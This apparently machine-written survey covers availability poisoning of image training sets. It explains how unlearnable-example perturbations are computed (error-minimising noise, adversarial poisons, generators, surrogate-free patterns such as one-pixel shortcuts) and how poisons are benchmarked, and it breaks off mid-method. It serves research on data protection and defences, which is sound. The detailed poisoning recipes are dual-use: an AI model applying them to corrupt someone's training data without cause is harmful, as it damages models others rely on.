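# Availability poisoning of image training sets: attacks, defences and fair benchmarking

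## What availability poisoning is and who does it to whom

Availability poisoning means altering images slightly before release so that a classifier trained on them has low accuracy on ordinary images. It is also called indiscriminate poisoning, because it lowers the model's performance overall. Researchers now propose it mostly as protection, where the person who alters the images is usually their owner and the target is someone who trains on them without permission. Images altered this way that keep their correct labels are called *unlearnable examples*.

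The art platform Cara shows why an image owner might want to use availability poisoning. The photographer Jingna Zhang launched it in 2023 for artists who did not want their work in AI training sets, and by August 2026 it had 1.5 million registered users, according to Nanda (2026) in *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats*. Cara used "NoAI" tags, anti-bot measures and a robots.txt file, the standard notice to web crawlers, which disallowed AI scraping. A Reddit user still copied more than 12 million images, about 12 terabytes, and put the cost at under $10, as PetaPixel reported in *Tech Bro Scrapes Anti-AI Photo App Cara, Then Gloats About It* (2026). Two more scrapes followed within nine days. According to Cara's own timeline, given by 林 (2026) in *作品進AI資料集後，創作者怎麼找*, the second scrape collected about 9 million image links, and the third collected about 123,000 images together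 with names, locations and posts.

The first scraper apologised and took the data down. When Nanda wrote, the second scraper's collection was still on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, despite many takedown requests. Tags and access controls had failed, and US law does not clearly forbid scraping public pages for AI training. Owners still control their pictures until they upload them.

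### The two-level objective

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters that takes in a picture's colour values and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. During training, a computer runs labelled pictures through the classifier in small batches, computes a *loss* that measures how far the scores are from the correct labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The trainer then measures test accuracy, the share of new pictures that the model labels correctly. This process assumes that the training pictures and the new ones come from the same source, which is no longer true once someone poisons the training set.

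Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, wrote the poisoner's problem as one optimisation nested inside another:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \big[ \mathcal{L}(F(x;\theta(\delta)),\, y) \big]$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\, y_i)$$

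The second line is easier to read first and describes the trainer's problem. $N$ is the number of training images, $x_i$ is the $i$-th image, $y_i$ is its label, and $\delta_i$ is the perturbation the poisoner has added to it. $F$ is the classifier, $\theta$ its parameters and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. The trainer looks for the parameters that minimise the total loss on the perturbed images. The result is written $\theta(\delta)$ because it depends on the perturbations, and the sign is "$\in$" because several parameter settings may give the same minimum loss.

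In the first line, the poisoner chooses $\delta$, the whole collection of perturbations, from the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$ to maximise the expected loss on a clean image $x$, which has no perturbation added, with label $y$. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of ordinary images, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of the bracketed loss over it. The trainer can carry out the second line correctly, and even drive the training loss almost to zero, and still get a model that performs badly on clean images.

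Nobody solves this problem exactly for a neural network, because a single step of the outer problem would require differentiating through a complete training run. Every practical attack therefore uses an easier substitute. Error-minimising noise, for instance, lowers the training loss on each image until the network has almost nothing left to learn from it.

The formula also covers only one trainer, but an owner has to worry about all of them. In *SoK*, a review of methods for keeping knowledge out of models, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) state the aim as keeping the model's performance on clean test data below a small threshold $\tau$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The owner wants $\alpha$ and $\tau$ to be small for every learning algorithm that a trainer might use. No one can try every algorithm, so a reported $\tau$ applies only to the few that someone has tried, and a trainer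 who uses a different one may get much better performance.

### What each side knows and controls

The threat model in *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives the owner full access to the images to be protected and to nothing else. The owner cannot see the rest of the training set, interfere with training, or revise an image after releasing it. Fowl and colleagues add that the poisoner does not know the trainer's architecture, initial parameters or training routine. The poisoner therefore computes perturbations on a *surrogate model*, a stand-in for the unknown one, and relies on them also working on the trainer's model.

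Fowl and colleagues, in most of their tests, and Huang and colleagues, in their main results, let the poisoner alter the entire training set, which is more than this description allows. Fowl and colleagues justify this with the example of a social media company that perturbs all its users' photos before displaying them. A platform like Cara could perhaps do that, but a single illustrator could not, and protection drops quickly once the trainer mixes in clean images. The owner must also guess the labels, since the formula uses $y_i$ and the trainer decides whether a photo counts as "dog" or "golden retriever".

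The trainer receives the images after the attacker has finished poisoning them, can compress, crop or filter them before training, and chooses the architecture and training procedure. Trainers differ in how much they know about the poison. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) distinguishes a trainer who is unaware of the poison but happens to use strong training methods, one who suspects poison but doesn't know which method made it, and one who designs a response to the specific method. An attack-agnostic defence is meant for the second trainer, so it uses the same settings against every attack. If researchers tune a defence separately for each attack, their results apply to a better-informed trainer, even if the paper calls the defence attack-agnostic.

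The vocabulary is confusing because many authors call poisoning a defence and the recovery of accuracy an attack, since the poisoner is usually the sympathetic party. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in their survey of protective perturbations, *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, that their terms invert the classical usage.

| Work | Whoever alters the images | Whoever trains on them |
|---|---|---|
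| Huang and colleagues | defender | no fixed name |
| Fowl and colleagues | poisoner, attacker | victim |
| *Beyond Full Poisoning* | data owner | data exploiter |
| Zhang, Xia and colleagues | defender | adversary |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | protector | adversary |

Here an *attack* is a method of making the poison, and a *defence* is a method the trainer uses to recover accuracy, even when a paper uses the terms the other way round. This choice of terms is not a judgement about who is in the right.

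### What it is not

A test-time adversarial example is a test picture with a small perturbation that makes an already trained model misclassify it. Availability poisoning instead alters the training pictures and leaves the test pictures unchanged. The two kinds of perturbation may look just alike, and the same algorithm may produce both. Fowl and colleagues showed that adversarial examples computed on one model work well as training poison for another.

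Attackers who use other kinds of poisoning also alter training data, but they want the model to keep working. In targeted poisoning, as *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes it, the attacker tries to make the model put one chosen test image into a chosen wrong class. A backdoor trains the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, but leaves accuracy on clean images intact, so it is useless to a data owner who wants the model to fail.

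Backdoors and availability poisoning overlap a bit more than their definitions suggest. Huang and colleagues pasted their poison patterns, one per class, onto clean test images to see whether the model would predict the pattern's class. With patterns designed to raise a model's error, it did so more than 75% of the time when only 20% of the training data was poisoned. Their own error-minimising patterns needed at least 80% poisoned data to have a similar effect. They conclude that their method differs from a backdoor, which is fair for low poisoning rates. At high rates the pattern does behave like a trigger, but the model also misclassifies clean images, which a backdoored model does not.

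Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular data from a model that has already learned from it (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*). It is different from availability poisoning, though the two sound related.

Glaze and Nightshade, the tools artists are most likely to have heard of, both come from Ben Zhao's team at the University of Chicago and target image generators. Glaze alters a posted artwork so that a model trained on the scraped copy produces poor imitations of the artist, according to LMU Magazine (2023). Nightshade tries to confuse a generator about what a picture shows. Zhao described it to Michigan Public (2023) as "a small poison pill inside an artwork", useful against future models but not against those already trained. Zhang, Chen and colleagues classify both tools as "generative unlearnable examples", and the set-up is similar, since the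 owner alters an image before releasing it and hopes the change will disrupt training. But these tools succeed when a generator produces bad or wrong pictures, whereas an availability poison succeeds when test accuracy is low, so results about one are weak evidence about the other. Cara has Glaze built in, as noted in Creative Bloq's *The rise of Cara*, and its scrapers had generators in mind, so experiments on classifiers cannot settle how well its artists were protected.

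### How large a change

Each pixel in a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value, stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255 and usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so its perturbation is a list of 3,072 numbers. A *norm* reduces that list to one number, and the budget, written ε, is the largest norm allowed.

Most papers use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest single change in the list. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by up to 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the range. Based on earlier work on adversarial examples, Huang and colleagues assume that people cannot see a change this small.

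Other attacks use the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If all $n$ values change by the full ε, the $\ell_2$ norm is ε√n. For a 32 by 32 image, this is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, when ε is 8/255, and about 1.30 when ε is 6/255. Any perturbation within 8/255 therefore has an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 1.74, but an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.74 also allows larger changes to individual pixels, such as turning one black pixel white (a norm of √3, or about 1.73) and leaving the other 1,023 untouched. The maximum $\ell_2$ norm for a given ε also increases with image size. For 8/255, it rises to about 12.2 at 224 by 224 pixels.

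Budgets can also differ under the same norm. Huang and colleagues used 8/255 on small images and 16/255 on larger ImageNet images, according to their appendix. Fowl and colleagues stayed at 8/255 or below on ImageNet, so the two sets of ImageNet results are not directly comparable.

Within a given budget, the poisoner can compute a separate perturbation for each image (*sample-wise*), giving $x_i+\delta_i$, or a single one for all images of a class (*class-wise*), giving $x_i+\delta_{y_i}$. A training set of 50,000 images in ten classes therefore needs 50,000 sample-wise perturbations but only ten class-wise ones. Huang and colleagues estimate that generating sample-wise noise takes roughly 60% of the computation of an ordinary training run, and class-wise noise roughly 10%, but they warn that a shared pattern is easier to expose.

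### The usual test bed

Four image collections recur in the experiments. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, and SVHN consists of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. For larger pictures, researchers often use 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, because training on all of it takes a lot of computation.

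The standard model is ResNet-18, a small 18-layer neural network. When Huang and colleagues trained it on clean data, it reached about 95% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, 96% on SVHN and 71% on CIFAR-100. On the ImageNet subset, it reached 77% in one set of runs but 60% in the sample-wise experiments, because those used only a fifth of the training images. A poisoned accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the clean-trained accuracy from the same set-up.

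ResNet-18 is often the poisoner's surrogate as well, which might make an attack look stronger than it would against other models. The difference was small for most models tested with sample-wise poison made on ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the poison left another ResNet-18 with 20% accuracy, and the deeper ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 with 19% and 20%. VGG-11, an older design, kept 29%.

### From support vector machines to unlearnable examples

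Availability poisoning is older than its use as protection. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) attacks a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. The attacker adds one point to the training data and leaves the existing points unchanged. The new point starts as a copy of a real example with its label flipped, and the attacker moves it step by step in the direction that raises the error on held-out data. The attacker can calculate the effect of each step because the solution of a support vector machine changes smoothly as a training point moves. On pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images, a single such point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs they displayed. Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew both the learning algorithm and the training data,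 which they called generally unrealistic but defended as a worst case.

Deep networks proved much harder to damage. A 2017 attack approximated the inner training problem with a few steps of descent, but Fowl and colleagues note that its own authors reported it did not work against deep networks. Researchers then let the poisoner alter the whole training set instead of a few points. Fowl and colleagues later tested two such methods from 2019 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. TensorClog, which tries to make the training signal vanish, left a ResNet-18 with 84% accuracy, compared with 91% for plain random noise. DeepConfuse reduced accuracy to 31%, but the poisoner first had to train a separate noise-generating network, which took five to seven days on a graphics processor even for simple datasets.

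Huang and colleagues coined the term "unlearnable examples" in 2021 and described the poisoner as an ordinary person protecting selfies. Li and colleagues date the whole field from that paper, which gives it slightly too much credit for the technique, since DeepConfuse came earlier. But the paper did change the purpose of the attack and make it stronger. In the same CIFAR-10 comparison, its error-minimising noise reduced the model's accuracy to 20%, where guessing would give 10%.

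## How the poison is made

The poisoner decides whether to use a surrogate model, what the perturbations should do to that model's loss, whether images of the same class share a perturbation, and how large a change to allow. Published attacks differ mostly in the first two choices.

Attacks that use a surrogate usually rely on *projected gradient descent* (PGD). Unlike training, PGD leaves the model's parameters fixed and changes the image instead. The computer works out how the loss would change with each colour value. It then moves every value by a small fixed amount in the helpful direction, and pulls back any value that has moved further than the budget allows:

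$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f'(x_t), y))\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $f'$ is the surrogate, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls the image back within the perturbation limit $\epsilon$. The minus sign lowers the loss, while changing it to a plus sign raises the loss and gives the standard method for producing test-time adversarial examples.

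### Error-minimising noise

Huang and colleagues look for perturbations that make the training images as easy as possible for the surrogate:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f'_\theta(x+\delta),\, y) \Big]$$

Both minimisations lower the same loss. The formula does not include the poisoner's real aim, a high loss on clean images, so experiments have to show that test accuracy is low.

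On CIFAR-10 the sample-wise version, usually abbreviated EM, runs as follows:

1. Take a ResNet-18 as surrogate and give every training image a perturbation.
2. Train the surrogate for 10 batches on the images with their current perturbations.
3. Freeze the surrogate and go through the whole training set. For each image, take 20 PGD steps that lower the loss, starting from its current perturbation and staying within 8/255.
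4. Measure the surrogate's error on the perturbed training images. If it is 1% or more, return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The step size is a tenth of the budget, so 20 steps are enough to move a colour value from one end of its permitted range to the other. Ten batches is very little training, since a single pass through CIFAR-10 takes 391 batches at the common size of 128. Huang and colleagues keep the surrogate's training short on purpose, probably because a barely trained network has learned little about recognising cats or trucks, so most of the fall in loss has to come from the noise. Over many rounds, the network and the noise settle on patterns that the network can easily match to labels. The 1% error at the end therefore shows that the perturbed images have become easy to classify, not that the surrogate is good at recognising objects.

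In the class-wise version, the poisoner updates each shared perturbation by a single PGD step per image to keep it from becoming too specific to one image. This version needs only 20% of the training images and stops at 10% error. It also did more damage in most tests. A ResNet-18 trained on images with class-wise noise had 16% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 20% and 15% for sample-wise noise.

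The poisoner can also make class-wise noise without using the images that need protecting. Huang and colleagues computed the noise on ImageNet, matched each CIFAR-10 class to a similar-looking ImageNet class (Siamese cat for cat, zebra for horse, ox for deer), and added the noise to CIFAR-10. Three networks trained on the poisoned images each had around 10% accuracy.

The sample-wise version is less convenient because the surrogate trains on the whole collection while the noise is being generated. Fowl and colleagues object that a social media company receives photos one after another and never has the complete set.

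### Raising the loss instead

Fowl and colleagues proposed the opposite objective. They first train a surrogate on clean images, for 40 passes through the data on CIFAR-10, and then never change it again. Writing $\theta^*$ for its fixed parameters, the poisoner solves

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\, y_i\big)$$

This gives ordinary adversarial examples, which the poisoner releases as training data with their correct labels. In a second version the poisoner chooses which mistake the surrogate should make:

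$$\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\, g(y_i)\big)$$

The function $g$ maps each class to a different one. On CIFAR-10 it moves each class three places down the list, so the poisoner pushes images of cats towards the frog class, frogs towards trucks and dogs towards ships. A poisoned dog image still looks like a dog to a person and keeps the label "dog", but the surrogate classifies it as a ship. Later papers call the method TAP, for targeted adversarial poisoning.

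At 8/255, the untargeted version left a ResNet-18 with 6% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the targeted version left it with 7%, both below the 10% expected by chance. The choice between them matters more on the full 1,000-class ImageNet, where clean training gave 67%, untargeted poison 37% and targeted poison 1.5%. Fowl and colleagues think this is because untargeted attacks push most images towards a small number of classes, so the added features are poor predictors of the label and the network does not learn to rely on them.

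Huang and colleagues had already tried sample-wise error-maximising noise and concluded that it did not work. They used 20 PGD steps where Fowl and colleagues used 250, and *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) attributes the different results to the number of steps. The ablation by Fowl and colleagues supports this explanation. The ResNet-18's accuracy was 76% after a one-step attack, 17% after 50 steps, 10% after 100 and 6% after 250. It is still a little surprising that 20 steps did so little when 50 did so much, and other differences between the two teams' set-ups might have contributed.

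Poison made with a ResNet-50, a MobileNetV2 or a small plain convolutional network as the surrogate worked nearly as well against a ResNet-18 as poison made with another ResNet-18. But when Fowl and colleagues used an adversarially trained surrogate, meaning one trained on images perturbed at each step to raise the loss, the model trained on the poison still reached 82% accuracy. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes, whereas a TAP poisoner needs a surrogate that small changes can fool.

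TAP computes each perturbation independently, so an owner can treat photos as they arrive. But it needs a surrogate, a model already trained on clean data of the same kind. Fowl and colleagues downloaded one for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, training the surrogate and making the poison typically took about six hours on four graphics processors, or roughly an eighth of that with a ready-made surrogate and a single attempt per image.

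### Why opposite objectives both work

Lowering the loss and raising it can both ruin a model because, in both cases, the poisoner adds features that go with the label throughout the training set. Error-minimising noise on dog pictures is a pattern that a network learns to associate with the label "dog", and clean test pictures do not have it. Targeted TAP noise on dog pictures consists of ship-like features, so the model learns to associate those features with "dog". It then tends to label clean pictures of ships as "dog", which is how accuracy can fall below chance.

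Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, worked this out for a simple case with two classes, $y=-1$ and $y=+1$. Each example has one strong feature with average value $y$, and $d$ weak features with average value $y\eta$, where $\eta$ is small. All of them have random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The averages for the positive class form the vector

$$\mu = (1, \eta, \dots, \eta)$$

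With a budget of $2\eta$, the poisoner can push the weak features against the label, which changes their average from $\eta$ to $-\eta$, or with the label, which changes it to $3\eta$. The best classifier for the poisoned data weights each feature by its poisoned average. If $v$ is the vector of those averages, the classifier's accuracy on clean data is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{v \cdot \mu}{\sigma \|v\|}\right)$$

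where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Tao and colleagues prove that both poisons always lower this accuracy, and that pushing against the label always lowers it more.

With $\sigma=1$, $\eta=0.01$ and 30,000 weak features, a classifier trained on clean data is right 97.7% of the time. Pushing against the label lowers that to 16%, because the weak features together outweigh the strong one and now point the wrong way. Pushing with the label lowers it only to 97.1%, because the classifier gives the weak features too much weight but they still point the right way on clean data.

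The theorem explains why TAP is so destructive, but it falls far short of explaining how error-minimising noise reduces a network's accuracy to 20%. The theorem's ideal classifier uses every feature in proportion to its value, but Tao and colleagues cite earlier findings that real networks tend to pick up a few easy features and neglect others that would also have helped. A network that relies almost entirely on the added pattern has learned little else it can use to classify images without it.

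Tao and colleagues also compared the two directions on real images, using a fixed model trained on clean data for both. Their *hypocritical perturbations* (HYPO) lower that model's loss on the correct label. EM has the same objective, but HYPO's surrogate is fully trained before the poisoning starts. Their adversarial perturbations push each image towards another class, as in targeted TAP. The table gives the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 poisoned with a budget of 8/255. Training on clean data gave 95%.

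| Perturbation | Separate for each image | Shared within a class |
|---|---|---|
| Towards another class | 16% | 9% |
| Towards the correct class (HYPO) | 61% | 14% |
| Random | not tested | 10% |

With a separate perturbation for each image, HYPO is by far the weakest, which agrees with the theorem. It is also much weaker than EM, which reached 20% in Huang and colleagues' experiments with the same objective, network and budget. The difference probably comes from the surrogate. If the surrogate already recognises dogs, strengthening features that dogs really have lowers its loss, and those features remain useful on clean images. With EM's half-trained surrogate, the noise can more easily become something unrelated to dogs.

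HYPO is cheap, however. Tao and colleagues needed 26 minutes to train the model and 13 minutes to perturb CIFAR-10.

### Shared or separate, and how large

The right-hand column of the table also shows that the objective hardly matters once all images of a class share a perturbation. Even random noise works if every dog gets the same noise, every cat gets another, and so on. Tao and colleagues made such noise in six seconds, though it failed against one architecture they tested, DenseNet-121. Huang and colleagues got a similar result but found that random noise does damage only after about 15 passes through the data, so a trainer who stops earlier escapes most of it. Their error-minimising noise worked from the start of training.

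Class-wise noise can be found by averaging many images of a class, which blurs out the subjects and exposes the shared pattern. Huang and colleagues tried two ways to make it harder to find. First, they picked one of two sets of class-wise noise at random for each image, which raised accuracy only from 16% to 25%. They also shrank the noise to a patch and pasted it at a random place in each image. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of the picture, kept accuracy down to 19%, but with an 8 by 8 patch accuracy recovered to 87%.

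The poisoner's last decision is the budget, and its effect depends heavily on the data. When Fowl and colleagues halved it from 8/255 to 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the poisoned ResNet-18 rose from 6% to 40% with untargeted poison and from 7% to 24% with targeted poison. On ImageNet, the same change made almost no difference to targeted poison, which still kept the model's accuracy down to 3.6%. This may be because larger pictures have many more values to change, so a smaller change to each is enough.

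### Simulating the training run

Two other attacks stay closer to the original two-level problem. They estimate how a trainer's model will turn out and adjust the perturbations accordingly.

The earlier of them is DeepConfuse, which Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, built around a *generator*, a second neural network that takes in an image and outputs a perturbation for it. The last layer can only produce values between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$, so the output always respects the budget. In each round, the poisoner trains a new classifier from scratch on the perturbed images and records its parameters and the batch at every step. The poisoner then replays the recording. At each step $i$, the classifier takes one trial training step on the perturbed batch, and the generator $g_\xi$ changes so that this step would have turned out worse for clean images:

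$$\theta' = \theta_i - \alpha_f \nabla_{\theta_i} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta_i}(x+g_\xi(x)),\, y\big), \qquad \xi \leftarrow \xi + \alpha_g \nabla_\xi \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta'}(x),\, y\big)$$

Feng and colleagues first tried updating the generator and the classifier in turn, but neither converged. They also give a version of their method that needs less memory, in which a copy of the generator learns while the classifier trains, then replaces the original at the end of each round.

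The attack takes days because it runs for 500 rounds. Tao and colleagues found that it took nearly 200 times as long as HYPO on CIFAR-10. On that dataset, a budget of 0.032 (about 8/255) cut a small convolutional network's accuracy from 77% to 29%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a budget of 0.3 cut accuracy from 99% to 0.25%. The MNIST poison also worked on a random forest and a support vector machine, neither of which is a neural network.

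Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, replaced the simulated training run with a formula. As a network's layers become wider, its behaviour during training gets easier to predict. In the limit of infinite width, a table of similarity scores between images, called the *neural tangent kernel*, determines it completely. If $n$ training images have labels $Y$, the average prediction of such networks on $m$ held-out images after training time $t$ is

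$$\bar f(X^m) = K^{m,n} (K^{n,n})^{-1} \big(I - e^{-\eta K^{n,n} t}\big)\, Y$$

$K^{n,n}$ holds the similarity scores among the training images, $K^{m,n}$ holds those between held-out and training images, and $\eta$ is now the learning rate. The perturbations change the training images and therefore the scores. Without training a model, the poisoner can calculate how each colour value affects the held-out loss, and then takes ten steps that raise that loss. The attack is known as NTGA.

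$K^{n,n}$ has a row and a column for every training image, so inverting it for a large dataset takes a lot of computation. Yuan and Wu therefore split the data into blocks and solve each one separately. The blocks need to be large because much of NTGA's strength comes from perturbations that work together across images. A ResNet-18 trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 still reached 90% accuracy with one image per block, compared with 80% for blocks of 100, 50% for blocks of 1,000 and 40% for blocks of 4,000. Even with the largest blocks, NTGA took only five hours, far less than DeepConfuse.

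The poisoner also chooses $t$, the point in training at which the poison should take effect. Small values produce smooth, simple patterns, and large values produce fine-grained ones. Setting $t$ to infinity does the most damage in the very long run, but trainers stop well before then. When the poison was made with a convolutional surrogate, a ResNet-18 kept 81% accuracy with $t$ infinite and 33% with $t$ at 8.

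### Generators that work on new images

DeepConfuse trains its generator on the same images that it later perturbs. A generator is more useful if the owner can train it once and then run every new photo through it. Each new photo then needs one pass through the network instead of hundreds of PGD steps, and it needs no label.

Liu, Wang and Gao (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*, proposed GUE for this purpose. They describe poisoning as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds as well as possible. The poisoner moves first, by choosing the generator's parameters $w$, and the trainer responds by fitting a classifier with parameters $\theta$. To avoid a full training run after every change, the algorithm checks how far the classifier is from a good response:

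$$\hat q(w,\theta) = J_c(w,\theta) - J_c\big(w,\theta^{T}(w)\big)$$

$J_c$ is the training loss on poisoned images, and $\theta^{T}(w)$ is the classifier after $T=10$ more training steps. If $\hat q$ is close to zero, further training would hardly help the trainer. The algorithm updates both networks together to raise the loss on clean images while lowering $\hat q$.

Liu and colleagues had to change the loss to make this work. The usual loss, cross-entropy, grows without limit as the classifier gives the right class a smaller probability. Its gradients became about 100 times larger than those of the replacement, and training did not converge. The replacement reaches its maximum when the classifier gives the right class zero probability and the wrong classes equal probability.

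GUE left a ResNet-18 with 13% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and four other architectures with 13% to 15%. When Liu and colleagues trained the generator on only 60% of the images and applied it to all of them, the ResNet-18's accuracy still fell to about 20%. They also prove that the game has an equilibrium and that, for certain losses, no poison could do more damage to the best-responding classifier than the equilibrium poison. The proof does not show that their algorithm finds this equilibrium, and the algorithm probably doesn't, because EM lowered accuracy to 10% in the same comparison.

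New photos may also differ in style or size from those the generator has seen, or show things that were not among its classes. Li, Cai and colleagues, in *Versatile Transferable Unlearnable Example Generator*, a 2025 paper, address this with VTG. Its objective is error-minimising, with two additions. During training, the poisoner also feeds the surrogate altered versions of the perturbed images, so that the noise has to work on unfamiliar-looking pictures. The second addition is a loss that ties the perturbations directly to the labels:

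$$\mathcal{L}_{PLC} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{\exp(S_{i,y_i})}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(S_{i,k})}$$

$B$ is the number of images in the batch, and $S_{i,k}$ measures how well the perturbation of image $i$ matches an encoding of the label $k$. The loss is small when each perturbation matches its own label better than any other, whatever the image shows. Li and colleagues report chance-level accuracy on familiar data and on data with new classes, and also tested new styles, resolutions and architectures.

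Several newer attacks also use generators. *One for All* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) aims at a universal generator that is not tied to one dataset or one way of labelling. *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples* (Qu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) aims to make the same altered image resist training for several vision tasks. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) is about trainers who start from a pretrained model. The generator networks have changed little. The one in *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) still shrinks the image through three layers, processes it in four blocks and enlarges it through three more layers, much like an ordinary image-to-image network.

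Other methods change the objective so that the poison survives adversarial training. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022), for example, adds a third level of optimization to EM's two.

### How far to trust the original figures

The accuracy figures above cannot be used to rank the attacks, because each paper trained its own models. Four later teams tested DeepConfuse on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255. The poisoned model's accuracy was 16% in the tests by Tao and colleagues, 23% in those by Liu and colleagues, 31% in those by Fowl and colleagues and 41% in those by Yuan and Wu. TAP reduced accuracy to 6% in its own paper and 20% in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, while EM went from 20% to 10%, so the order of the two reversed. The teams differed in how long they trained, whether they stopped early and how they generated the poison, and any of these can change the accuracy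 by ten points or more.

### Poison without a surrogate

Random class-wise noise works, which suggests that a poisoner may not need a trained network. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* uses only linear classifiers as surrogates. Four other attacks use no surrogate. Instead, the poisoner designs a pattern that a network will pick up easily and adds it to each image according to its label.

**Linearly separable blocks (LSP).** Yu and colleagues noticed in 2022 that the perturbations of existing attacks are almost *linearly separable*, meaning that a classifier that only computes weighted sums can tell an image's class from the perturbation alone. They therefore generated perturbations with this property directly. The poisoner picks a random centre for each class in a low-dimensional space, then draws a point near that centre for each image, so images of the same class get similar but not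 identical perturbations. Each coordinate of the point sets the strength of one colour in one square block of the image. With blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, a CIFAR-10 image has 16 blocks and three colours, so 48 numbers describe the entire perturbation. Finally, the poisoner scales the perturbation to an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.30.

**Autoregressive noise (AR).** An autoregressive process produces a series in which each number is a weighted sum of the preceding ones, usually plus a random term:

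$$x_t = \beta_1 x_{t-1} + \beta_2 x_{t-2} + \dots + \beta_p x_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t$$

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues adapted this to images in 2022. They drop the random term and use a window of 3 by 3 pixels, in which the other eight values determine the one in the bottom right corner. For an image of class $y$, the perturbation at row $i$ and column $j$ of one colour channel is

$$\delta_{i,j} = \sum_{\substack{0 \le a,b \le 2 \\ (a,b)\neq(0,0)}} \beta^{(y)}_{a,b}\; \delta_{i-a,\,j-b}$$

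The poisoner fills the first two rows and columns with random numbers, then applies the rule from left to right and top to bottom. Each class has its own eight coefficients for each colour channel. Some choices of coefficients make the numbers grow without limit, so the poisoner discards those. Finally, the poisoner scales the result to an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.

Because the starting numbers differ, no two images get the same perturbation, and averaging the images of a class does not reveal a shared picture. What they share is the rule, which a convolutional network can detect very easily. Such a network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Moving everything in the recurrence to one side gives

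$$\delta_{i,j} - \sum_{(a,b)\neq(0,0)} \beta^{(y)}_{a,b}\; \delta_{i-a,\,j-b} = 0$$

The left side is the output of a 3 by 3 filter with weights of 1 in the corner and $-\beta^{(y)}_{a,b}$ elsewhere. Applied to the perturbation alone, this filter gives zero everywhere for class $y$, but generally not for other classes. The coefficients do not depend on the images, so the poisoner can reuse them for another dataset.

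**The one-pixel shortcut (OPS).** Wu and colleagues, also in 2022, changed a single pixel in each image. All images of a class get the same colour at the same position. The poisoner wants a colour that is far from what the images of the class normally have there, and far by a similar amount in every image. For a position $p$ and a colour $c$, the change to an image $x$ is

$$d_{p,c}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{3} |x_{p,j} - c_j|$$

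where $j$ runs over red, green and blue. For each class $k$, with training images $D_k$, the poisoner chooses

$$(p_k, c_k) = \arg\max_{p,\,c} \; \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{x \in D_k}\, d_{p,c}(x)}{\mathrm{var}_{x \in D_k}\, d_{p,c}(x)}$$

The search only considers colours whose three values are each 0 or 1. CIFAR-10 images have 1,024 pixel positions, so with eight possible colours the search can try all 8,192 combinations for each class. If pictures of ships almost always have a bright sky in the top row, for instance, a black pixel there would score well. The poisoner then writes the winning colour at the winning position in every image of the class. The colour values of that pixel can change by as much as the full range, so OPS far exceeds a budget of 8/255 even though it leaves more than 99.9% of the pixels unchanged.

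**Class-wise blurring (CUDA).** Sadasivan and colleagues proposed CUDA in 2023. The name stands for convolution-based unlearnable dataset and has nothing to do with Nvidia's software. Instead of adding a pattern, the poisoner blurs all images of a class with the same filter $K_y$ and rescales the result:

$$x' = \frac{x * K_y}{\max(x * K_y)}$$

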